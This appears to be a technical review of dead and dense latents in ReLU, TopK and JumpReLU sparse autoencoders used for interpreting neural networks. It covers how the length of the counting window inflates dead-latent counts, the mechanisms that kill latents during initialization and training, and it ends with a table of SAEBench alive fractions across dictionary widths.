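# Dead and dense latents in ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders as dictionaries grow wider

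## Sparse dictionaries, and how dead and dense latents are counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that researchers use to interpret the internal activity of another network. When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of a word), each of its layers produces an activation, which is a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Single coordinates are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from activations without labels. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognizable concept.

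Each dictionary entry corresponds to one hidden unit of the autoencoder, called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", a word that also refers to the concepts inside the network under study. After training, some latents, called dead latents, never fire on any text that researchers show them. A few others, called dense latents, fire on a large share of tokens. Dead latents make a dictionary's nominal size misleading. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) point out in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% of them dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The percentage of latents counted as dead depends on how long researchers wait before declaring a latent dead, and research groups wait for very different lengths of time.

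### Why the dictionary is wider than the activation

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. Networks seem to get around this limit by superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so a readout along one also picks up its neighbours. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. For example, when two features share one dimension, the best linear readout recovers half the variance of each, whereas a readout with a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) recovers nearly all of it as the features become rare. To list the features of a network in superposition, a dictionary therefore needs more entries than the activation has dimensions.

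Nobody knows how many features a language model has. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They reasoned that a model with such broad capabilities must use a very large number of sparse features, and they found that larger subject models need wider autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. Their wider dictionaries were also generally better at recovering concepts chosen in advance, such as sentiment or the language of a text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, assume that every SAE for a language model has fewer latents than the model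 has features.

However, Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a direction for every point in the space. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the network's structure, so lower reconstruction error is at best indirect evidence that the added latents are useful.

### The encoder, the decoder and three activation functions

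Let *x* be an activation with *d* coordinates and let *n* be the width of the dictionary. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, with a general activation function σ, the autoencoder computes

$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(h), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Row *i* of the encoder matrix is the direction latent *i* detects, and column *i* of the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vector *h* holds the pre-activations, one number per latent. Latent *i* fires on a token when its output *z<sub>i</sub>* is above zero, and L0 is the mean number of latents firing per token. The reconstruction error (MSE) is the mean of ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers often divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation. Some implementations don't subtract the bias before encoding, which doesn't affect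 what follows.

The designs differ in σ and in what forces most of the outputs to zero. The oldest of the three uses the ReLU, σ(h) = max(0, h), together with a penalty on the sum of the outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The coefficient λ sets the balance between sparsity and accuracy, and training determines the resulting L0. Because the L1 penalty grows with magnitude, it pulls every latent's output towards zero, including those of latents that should fire strongly. The penalty can also be lowered without increasing sparsity, since halving a latent's output and doubling its decoder column halves its penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. One remedy is to hold the decoder columns at unit length. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder column.

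TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on *k*-sparse autoencoders, removes the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so L0 equals *k* by construction and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Whether a latent fires then depends on its rank among all the others, so the same pre-activation may be high enough on one token and too low on another.

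JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold θ<sub>i</sub>. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(h_i) = h_i \, H(h_i - \theta_i), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 ,$$

where *H* is one for positive arguments and zero for negative ones. The L0 penalty counts active latents and charges the same for a weak firing as for a strong one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, motivate the threshold with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, though still sometimes positive, when it is absent. A ReLU lets those small positive values through as false alarms. Lowering the encoder bias would remove them, at the price of shrinking the genuine firings as well, whereas a threshold removes them and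 leaves the rest untouched. The count does not change smoothly with the threshold, so the thresholds have to learn from an approximate gradient.

Gao and colleagues observe that, without the encoder bias, TopK amounts to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly *k* latents pass it. The TopK autoencoders released with SAEBench, a public benchmark, also come with a fixed threshold for use after training. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes this threshold as the *k*-th largest pre-activation, averaged over tokens.

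### Density falls as the dictionary widens

The density of latent *i*, written *p<sub>i</sub>*, is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. Adding up the densities of all latents gives the expected number of firings per token, which is L0. Hence

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{L_0}{n}.$$

Mean latent density equals L0 divided by the dictionary width for every activation function, whether or not latents fire independently. If L0 stays fixed while the width doubles, the mean density halves. Dead latents count as zeros in that mean, so the mean density of the live latents alone is L0 divided by the number of live latents.

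In all three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The average latent therefore fired less than once in 3,500 tokens in the one-million-latent dictionary, and less than once in 110,000 tokens in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

A typical latent fires less often than the mean density of L0/*n*. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of density is roughly Gaussian across latents, with a peak that moves down as the width grows at fixed *k*. Density itself therefore has a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. For illustration, if one standard deviation were a factor of ten, the median density would be about a fourteenth of L0/*n*.

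### What counts as dense

Researchers most commonly call a latent dense when it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also counted latents that fire on more than 1%, and their results depend on the threshold. They compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents above 10% than Gated SAEs, except where all three had almost none. Gated SAEs had about as many latents above 1% as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the less sparse dictionaries.

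The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the dictionary's width. Since the densities sum to L0, fewer than 10 × L0 latents can have a density above 10%, at any width. At an L0 of 100, fewer than 1,000 latents can be dense, which is under a quarter of a dictionary of 4,096 and under 1% of one of 131,072. The percentage of dense latents can therefore fall with width while their number stays the same, so a comparison across widths needs the number. One of the TopK autoencoders that Yin and colleagues study has 4,096 latents and an L0 of 640, which gives a mean density of 15.6%, above the usual 10% threshold for a dense latent.

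To find dictionaries that are no longer sparse, Gao and colleagues average the density of the *d* densest latents, where *d* is the number of coordinates in the activation. This measure doesn't need a threshold. They worry that, once *k* comes near *d*, an autoencoder can do well by learning the few directions of greatest variance and using them on nearly every input, much as principal component analysis would.

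### What counts as dead

Simon and colleagues define a dead latent as one that never activates on any input. No experiment can test every input, so in practice researchers use a finite sample. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training. Gao and colleagues adopted the same figure and also used it during training to decide which latents an auxiliary loss should help.

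The rule of Rajamanoharan and colleagues looks equivalent but is looser. They count a latent as dead when its density is below one in 10 million, and they measured density on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 10.24 million tokens. A latent that fired exactly once in that sample has a measured density of 0.98 in 10 million, and so falls on the dead side of the line. (They left special tokens out of the count. If those made up more than about 2% of the sample, a single firing would be enough to save the latent.)

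Yin and colleagues report the alive fraction, the share of latents that fire at least once in 4,096,000 evaluation tokens. For two of their three language models, the training text comes from the Pile, which includes computer code, and the evaluation text comes from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A latent that specializes in code may work properly but not fire on web pages. During training, they use a much shorter window and flag a latent if it doesn't fire for 100 steps of 2,048 tokens each, or 204,800 tokens.

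Outside language modelling, the window may be the size of the data set rather than a round number. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAEs on the text embeddings behind a medical search system, counts a latent as dead when it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries.

### How the window length changes the count

Suppose that a latent has density *p* and that its firings on different tokens are independent. The probability that it stays silent over *N* tokens is

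$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A latent that fires on one token in 10 million is expected to fire 0.41 times in a sample of 4.1 million tokens, so it looks dead with probability e<sup>−0.41</sup>, or about 66%. In a sample of 10 million tokens, the probability is e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%. It roughly doubles, to 73%, under the rule that still counts a latent as dead if it fires once in 10.24 million tokens, even though the two windows are almost the same length. The table applies the same arithmetic to three densities.

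| Convention | Rule for "dead" | Density 10⁻⁶ | Density 10⁻⁷ | Density 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | no firing in 10 million tokens | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | at most one firing in 10.24 million tokens | 0.04% | 73% | 99.5% |
| Yin and colleagues, evaluation | no firing in 4.1 million tokens | 1.7% | 66% | 96% |
| Yin and colleagues, flag during training | no firing in 204,800 tokens | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
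| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | no firing in 1 million samples | 37% | 90% | 99% |

*Probability that a living latent of the given density looks dead, if its firings are independent.*

Real firings are not independent. A latent for a rare language or an obscure piece of software fires many times within one document and then stops for a long stretch. The chance of missing it therefore depends on the number of bursts. If firings come in bursts of ten, a latent of density 10⁻⁷ has about a 90% chance of never firing in a 10-million-token sample, instead of 37%. The table's figures are too low for latents like these.

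The sample size matters even before training begins. Simon and colleagues derive the share of latents that a ReLU autoencoder should show as dead at initialization, and the number of evaluation samples *N* appears in the formula:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and γ, the mean offset ratio, compares the size of the mean activation with the variation around it. A larger sample contains more extreme tokens, some of which push borderline latents above zero. When γ is 5, the formula gives 20% dead latents for 100,000 samples and 15% for 10 million.

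As width grows with L0 and the window fixed, densities fall and more living latents drop below the cut-off. If *k* = 32, densities have the spread of one factor of ten from above, and no latent is truly dead, then about 0.3% of latents would be counted as dead over a 10-million-token window at a width of 32,768, 8% at one million and 38% at 16 million. The average latent would fire nearly 10,000 times within the window at the smallest width and only 19 times at the largest. A fixed window therefore overstates the dead fraction more in wider dictionaries, and a plot of that fraction against width will slope upwards even if no latents die during training. To keep the measurement comparable, the window would have to lengthen in proportion to *n*/L0.

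The size of the error in real dictionaries is less certain. Gao and colleagues counted only 7% dead in their 16-million-latent autoencoder, far below the 38% in the illustration, so their densities cannot have followed the assumed distribution. This is probably because their auxiliary loss starts to send gradient to a latent once it has been silent for 10 million tokens, which makes 10⁻⁷ close to a floor on density. The window matters less at more modest widths. In the widest and sparsest dictionaries that Yin and colleagues evaluate, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 20, the average latent should fire about 1,250 times in the sample. The same assumed spread would then produce only about 2% of false deaths, so a dead fraction of tens of percent at that width needs another explanation.

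In experiments on synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents counted as dead can still fire. They built activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on them. At an L0 of 15, the lowest they tried, dead latents became more common in two variants of TopK: BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, and Matryoshka SAEs, which also require nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. These latents still fired occasionally, but far less often than needed to count as alive within the window.

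The rarest feature in the synthetic data fires on roughly one sample in 2,000, so a latent that tracked it would fire about 500 times in the million samples that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for counting. Latents that fire much less often than that match no feature in the data, not even a rare one, and the two researchers suspect that training had settled into a poor local minimum. In a language model, whose true features are unknown, a firing count alone cannot distinguish a latent for a very rare concept from one that has failed in this way.

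## Why latents stop firing

If a latent outputs zero on every token, small changes to its weights don't alter the reconstruction, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged. It can fire again only if something else in the autoencoder changes first. What has to change depends on why the latent stopped firing. The causes range from the position of the activations before training starts to a single oversized step during training.

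### No output, no gradient

Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the encoder direction of latent *i*, *v<sub>i</sub>* its decoder direction, and *r* = *x* − *x̂* the error left on a token. For a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, the gradients on that token are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = (\lambda - 2\, r \cdot v_i)\,\sigma'(h_i)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2\, z_i\, r .$$

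The factor σ′(*h<sub>i</sub>*) is one if the latent fires and zero if it doesn't. TopK has the same gradients with λ = 0, and a latent outside the top *k* counts as silent however large its pre-activation is. Both expressions are zero on a token where the latent is silent. A latent that fires on other tokens still receives gradient from those, but one that is silent on every token receives none, not even on its encoder bias. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) call this condition feature starvation in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

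JumpReLU latents also receive no ordinary gradient when their pre-activations are below their thresholds. The approximate gradient that trains a threshold is non-zero only for pre-activations in a narrow band around that threshold. In the JumpReLU runs of Simon and colleagues, the bandwidth was 0.001, so a latent well below its threshold did not receive this gradient either.

A silent latent can still start firing again when parameters other than its own change. The shared bias *b*<sub>pre</sub> enters every latent's pre-activation, and training keeps updating it as long as some latents fire. In a TopK autoencoder, changes to the live latents' weights can also revive a silent latent, because those weights determine the pre-activation it must exceed to be selected.

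### A constant shift that no token overcomes

Simon and colleagues found that in many models most latents are already dead before the first training step. They explain this by splitting the activation into its mean μ and the variation around it. With all biases at zero, as at the start of training, the pre-activation becomes

$$h_i(x) = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

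The signal depends on the input, but the shift is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that coordinate is +0.01 gets a shift of +10 and fires on every token, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and never fires.

They derive a death rate from this using the fact that encoder directions start as random unit vectors. In *d* dimensions, the projection of a random unit vector onto a fixed vector is close to Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √*d*. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√*d* across latents. A typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√*d* across tokens, where σ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. The mean offset ratio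 is γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the first standard deviation divided by the second, and it doesn't depend on *d* because the √*d* factors cancel.

A latent with a negative shift survives if at least one of *N* tokens produces a signal that lifts it above zero. The largest of *N* Gaussian draws is about *C* standard deviations above their mean, where *C* is the constant in the earlier formula for initial death. *C* is 3.72 for 10,000 tokens, 4.26 for 100,000 and 4.75 for a million. Latents with a shift below −*C*‖σ‖/√*d* stay negative on the whole sample, so the share dead by ReLU is Φ(−*C*/γ). This share approaches one half as γ grows, because a random direction is as likely to point away from the mean as towards it.

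TopK sets a higher bar than zero. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal can hardly reorder them, and nearly the same *k* latents have the largest pre-activations on every token. The bar then sits at the (1 − *k*/*n*) quantile of the shifts, which is *t<sub>k</sub>*‖μ‖/√*d*. Replacing zero with this bar in the argument above gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

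The dead fraction includes latents that are negative on every token, since they can't reach the top *k* either. It is at most 1 − *k*/*n*, or 99.2% for *k* = 64 and a width *n* of 8,192. The few latents above the top-*k* cutoff fire on almost every token, so a large offset produces dense latents as well as dead ones.

### How well the formulas predict initial death

On synthetic activations with a controlled γ, the share of dead latents always rose with γ. Simon and colleagues then measured 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at initialization was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK, with nothing fitted to the data.

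At least some of the absolute values also fit the TopK formula, which a rank correlation alone cannot show. The protein models AlphaFold3 and ESM3 each have a layer with γ near 15. For 8,192 latents and *k* = 64, the formula gives 98.4% dead latents at that γ, and both layers started with about 98% dead.

The prediction depends on how γ is measured. Multiplying a token's activation by a constant scales all its pre-activations equally without changing their ranking, so differences in activation length between tokens shouldn't affect which latents die. But these differences inflate σ, which makes γ look smaller. Simon and colleagues therefore normalize each token before computing γ. Without this step, the correlation across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model, was −0.61, which has the wrong sign.

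Other errors come from the formulas' assumptions. When the signal has heavier tails than a Gaussian, rare extreme tokens activate latents that the ReLU formula predicts are dead. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations from the mean, compared with the predicted 4.3. Some layers of ESM3 and its relative ESM2-650M had 5 to 15% fewer dead ReLU latents than the formula predicts. The TopK formula is close only when γ is above about 3, because at smaller values the threshold varies from token to token. Neither formula accounts for activations that vary in only a few directions, which can leave latents dead even when the mean is zero.

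### What the formulas imply for wider dictionaries

Width *n* enters the TopK formula through *t<sub>k</sub>*, which rises with *n* when *k* is fixed, but it does not appear in the ReLU formula. The figures below are calculated from the two formulas, not measured.

| Width | *t<sub>k</sub>* | Dead by ReLU, γ = 5 | Dead by TopK, γ = 5 | Live in TopK, γ = 5 | Live in TopK, γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
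| 8,192 | 2.42 | 20% | 94.1% | about 480 | about 135 |
| 65,536 | 3.10 | 20% | 98.8% | about 810 | about 160 |
| 1,048,576 | 3.84 | 20% | 99.9% | about 1,460 | about 195 |

*Predicted state at random initialization, with* k *= 64 and* C *= 4.26 (100,000 evaluation tokens).*

With γ = 5, a TopK dictionary eight times as wide starts with only about 1.7 times as many live latents. Multiplying the width by 128 gives about three times as many. At γ = 15, extra width adds almost no live latents. In a ReLU autoencoder, the number of live latents grows in proportion to the width, because whether a latent is live depends on its own shift and not on the other latents. Raising *k* in proportion to *n* would keep the share of live latents in a TopK autoencoder constant, but would make the code denser.

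These numbers describe the moment before training. They would matter little if dead latents came back quickly, and some of them do.

### Two ways back

To study how dead latents recover, Simon and colleagues trained small TopK autoencoders on synthetic activations for up to two million steps of 4,096 samples each. They divided the dead latents into those that had lost every TopK competition and those with a negative pre-activation on every input. At γ = 20, the first group revived within about 200,000 steps. The number of latents in the second group fell much more slowly, and some were still dead at the end. When the researchers froze the shared bias, the first group revived almost as before, but none of the second group did.

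Competition losers return because the live latents change. Latents that point along the mean fire on every input and quickly learn to reconstruct it. Once they have done so their outputs shrink, the bar falls, and other latents enter the top *k*. The same downward movement also pushes some latents below zero, so one kind of death partly replaces the other. At γ = 20 these new deaths offset about half of the revivals, and from γ = 30 upwards they offset nearly all of them. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. A flat curve of total deaths can therefore hide a large turnover. (The auxiliary loss AuxK prevents many of these conversions at moderate γ but doesn't speed up the bias.)

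Latents with negative pre-activations depend on the bias *b*<sub>pre</sub> reaching the mean μ, which removes the shift. At γ of 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to μ within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20 it covered about 90% in two million steps, and at 30 or more it covered only 50 to 70%, with 75 to 90% of latents still dead.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. Changing an encoder weight has an effect proportional to the size of the input, whereas changing the bias has the same effect whatever the input. The weights can therefore adapt to a large mean in a few small steps, while the bias has to move the full distance to the mean. The weights also remove the error that would otherwise move the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the weights were trained too, it reached 87% after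 a million.

Recovery time therefore depends on the absolute length of the mean, which γ doesn't measure. The AlphaFold3 and ESM3 layers with γ near 15 began with the same share of dead latents, but AlphaFold3's mean is about 160 times as long. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. After 100,000 steps on three real models, the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean.

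Even the quick route takes 200,000 steps, or about 820 million samples at 4,096 per step. That is twice as many samples as Simon and colleagues used by default to train their autoencoders on real models. The step counts may not carry over to real models, though, because the synthetic dictionaries had only 100 latents. In the real models, the exchange between the two kinds of death happened within the first 100,000 steps.

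### Latents that die during training

A mean offset cannot account for all the dead latents in language models. GPT-2 has γ below 1 in its middle layers, and Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents with none dead at a middle layer of every language model they tried. But Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead in language models when they used no remedies. They report that in larger autoencoders a growing share of latents stops firing during training, which means those latents were alive before.

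A sparsity penalty can make a latent stop firing. In the gradient given earlier, the penalty λ works against the term 2*r*·*v<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how much the reconstruction would gain from a larger output. If the gain is below λ on most of the tokens where a latent fires, each update lowers its pre-activations until it no longer fires. Neither term then pushes its pre-activations up or down, so this gradient cannot make it fire again. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 3.5 after removing the mean, so that no latent was dead at the start. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, about 80% died during training. Lowering *k* during a TopK run can also make latents stop firing.

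Large weight updates also kill latents. Norton (2026) estimates how far a single update can move a pre-activation in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*. Under Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, one update changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate. If all the changes push the pre-activation in the same direction, it moves by about the learning rate times the number of inputs. A latent whose pre-activation ends up below zero on every token gets no gradient to correct the overshoot.

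A large mean offset makes such deaths more common. Norton trained ReLU autoencoders with 6,144 latents on GPT-2 activations and shifted the activations along their mean to change γ, which is naturally about 0.9. The median share of dead latents after training was 0.2% at the natural offset, 23% at twice that, 84% at four times and 99% at eight times. The ReLU formula gives only about 10% and 26% dead at initialization for the two largest offsets. Most of the latents that died had been alive at the start, and most were dead by step 50. When Norton tripled the learning rate to 0.003, 41% died even at the natural offset, compared with 0.5% when the mean was removed.

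Norton kept the overall size of the inputs fixed, so a larger offset also left less variation to reconstruct, which confounded the experiment by making the sparsity penalty relatively stronger. The dead share still rose overall with the offset when Norton rescaled the penalty to match, and when Norton removed it. But without a penalty, the dead share was already high at the natural offset, and Norton could not explain why. The runs cover one layer of one small model, and Norton did not test whether a large offset and a large step do more harm together than either does alone.

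The optimizer can harm latents that fire rarely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, point to stale momentum, which earlier work had identified as a cause of dead units. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Both averages decay while a latent's gradient is exactly zero, although Wang and colleagues write that momentum accumulates while a latent is inactive. The danger comes from the small divisor that remains. At the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first gradient after a long inactive period immediately moves a weight by about three times the learning rate, and by about thirty times in total as the momentum runs down. One unusual token can therefore change a latent's weights drastically. Wang and colleagues found that an optimizer that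 skips inactive latents greatly reduced the number of dead latents in very wide dictionaries.

### Activations that vary in few directions

Removing the mean centers every latent's pre-activation around zero, but latents can still have unequal chances of reaching the top *k*. The variance of a latent's pre-activation is *w<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*, where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the latent's encoder vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If nearly all the variance lies along a few directions, only latents whose encoder vectors point along those directions produce large pre-activations, and these latents fill the top *k* on nearly every token.

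Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, is the extreme case in the survey by Simon and colleagues. Four of its 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance at the layer they studied. Before training, 96% of latents were dead. Subtracting the mean removed all the deaths caused by ReLU but left 73% of latents dead from TopK, and about 58% were still dead after training. To test the cause, the researchers gradually evened out the variances of the components without changing their directions. The share of latents dead before training fell steadily from 73% and reached zero a little over halfway to equal variances.

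Variance only partly determines which latents die. Live latents in Evo1 had a median variance 2.9 times that of dead ones, but the two groups overlapped. A latent of moderate variance can still be outranked every time if it follows the same underlying pattern as a stronger latent, because both peak on the same tokens and the stronger one peaks higher.

A milder form of the problem is common in language models. Wang and colleagues measured the effective rank of activations (the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values), which is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial part of the variation. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, 76% of latents were dead on the attention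 output of layer 7, compared with 0.06% on the residual stream at the same layer.

Effective rank doesn't explain all the differences in Wang and colleagues' data. With the same width and an L0 of 32, 6.7% of residual-stream latents were dead at layer 7, 46% at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, although effective rank was nearly the same at all three layers (3,611 to 3,664 out of 4,096). Wang and colleagues call the causal mechanism unresolved. Their best evidence for a causal role is that the number of dead latents dropped sharply when they initialized the latents inside the high-variance directions and left the data unchanged. Initializing them in a random subspace of the same size increased the number of dead latents.

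Overlap between the underlying features may also make competition between latents unequal. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that when dictionary directions overlap strongly, a small change in the activation can change which latents belong in the best sparse code, and that a single-layer encoder cannot learn such an unstable rule. They built synthetic data from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. TopK lost few latents when the directions were independent, but it lost more than 95% of the dictionary at typical sparsity levels when every direction contained a large common component.

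The common component also gives the data a large mean if the feature strengths are positive, or puts most of the variance into one direction if they have mixed signs. Both are known causes of dead latents, so the experiment doesn't show that overlap alone kills latents.

Differences in the length of tokens' activation vectors can also distort the competition between latents. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, studied BatchTopK, which ranks the pre-activations of a whole batch together. Tokens with longer activation vectors have larger pre-activations, so they get a disproportionate share of the batch's active latents. Latents that respond to length then crowd out those that respond to content, so the content latents rarely fire and rarely learn. Ordinary TopK ranks latents separately for each token, so the length of a token's activation vector cannot change the ranking,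 but Naihin and Stambler argue that unequal lengths of the encoder directions distort it in a similar way.

Tripling the width of a standard BatchTopK dictionary at the same L0 raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live latents grew only about 1.4 times. The shared bias starts at the centre of the activations, so the mean offset is an unlikely cause. These latents may not stay dead with longer training. The study's main BatchTopK dictionary, with 65,536 latents and 500 million training tokens, had no dead latents, while most of the experiments on mechanisms used 50 million tokens or fewer.

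### Fewer firings per latent

Width also affects latents that are alive and compete on equal terms. With a mean density of L0/*n*, the average latent in a run of *T* training tokens fires

$$\frac{T \cdot L_0}{n}$$

times. Since a latent learns only from tokens on which it fires, this is also the number of tokens that contribute to its training. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of various widths on 800 million tokens each. At their usual L0 of 50, the average latent fires about 1.2 million times during training if the dictionary has 32,768 latents, but only about 38,000 times if it has 1,048,576. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, that is six firings per latent in the narrower dictionary and one firing for every five latents in the wider one. Most latents fire less often than the average, so many of them go through long silences, and a long silence is what makes Adam's next step too large.

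In practice, longer training only partly makes up for this. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to converge grows roughly as *n*<sup>0.6</sup> for GPT-2 small and *n*<sup>0.65</sup> for GPT-4. At fixed *k*, the number of firings per latent at convergence therefore falls as *n*<sup>−0.4</sup> or *n*<sup>−0.35</sup>, so a dictionary eight times as wide gives each latent a little under half as many. They note that this trend must eventually break down, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. They also found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as 1/√*n*, so updates become smaller as well as less frequent.

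A latent that fires rarely, though not dead, may seem only partly learned when training stops. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a similar effect in toy networks with 20 hidden units. Features active on very few inputs received gradients rarely and converged more slowly, though they were no harder to learn. Training long enough for common features left the rare ones undertrained, which at first looked like a real property of the network.

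The same ratio may explain a result in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which trained TopK autoencoders on a weather-forecasting network. Dead latents took much longer to disappear at lower *k*, especially in wider autoencoders, and some autoencoders never lost them, even with an auxiliary loss. Lowering *k* and raising *n* both reduce the number of firings per latent, but they also raise the TopK threshold *t<sub>k</sub>*. Slow learning and unequal competition would therefore produce the same pattern. Separating them would require a run in which *T* grows in proportion to *n*/*k*.

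## How the dead fraction grows with width in each architecture

The explanations for dead latents imply different effects of width. If a constant shift in the activations kills latents, the dead share should stay the same at every width in a ReLU dictionary, while most of the latents added to a TopK dictionary should start out dead. If latents die because they fire too rarely, the dead share should grow with width in every architecture. Testing this requires dictionaries that differ only in width, which are rare because researchers usually also give wider dictionaries more data or a different learning rate. The autoencoders released with SAEBench come closest to meeting this requirement.

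### The SAEBench dictionaries

SAEBench includes ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. They reconstruct the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model with 768 coordinates per activation, and at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304. Yin and colleagues ran one evaluation on all of them. They put 20.5 million tokens at about 4% of the training budget, so each autoencoder saw roughly 500 million. (Their appendix describes the Gemma release as having only 4,096 latents, but their results cover all three widths.)

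| Subject model | Nominal L0 | JumpReLU | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 20 | 62.2 / 40.9 / 22.0 | 99.8 / 98.6 / 90.3 | – |
| Pythia-160m | 40 | 75.9 / 52.2 / 27.0 | 99.9 / 99.1 / 87.6 | 74.8 / 73.1 / 66.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 80 | 87.9 / 51.3 / 24.2 | 100.0 / 99.3 / 79.6 | 75.9 / 74.0 / 68.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 160 | 81.0 / 41.5 / 17.5 | 99.5 / 94.6 / 66.1 | 76.2 / 74.4 / 69.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 89.0 / 71.9 / 50.8 | 99.8 / 97.3 / 87.3 | – |
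| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 99.6 / 89.5 / 66.8 | 99.9 / 99.3 / 89.8 | 78.6 / 77.7 / 71.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 160 | 99.6 / 98.1 / 71.7 | 99.9 / 99.4 / 90.4 | 79.0 / 78.1 / 73.0 |

*Percentage of latents alive at widths of 4,096 / 16,384 / 65,536, from the evaluation by Yin and colleagues.*

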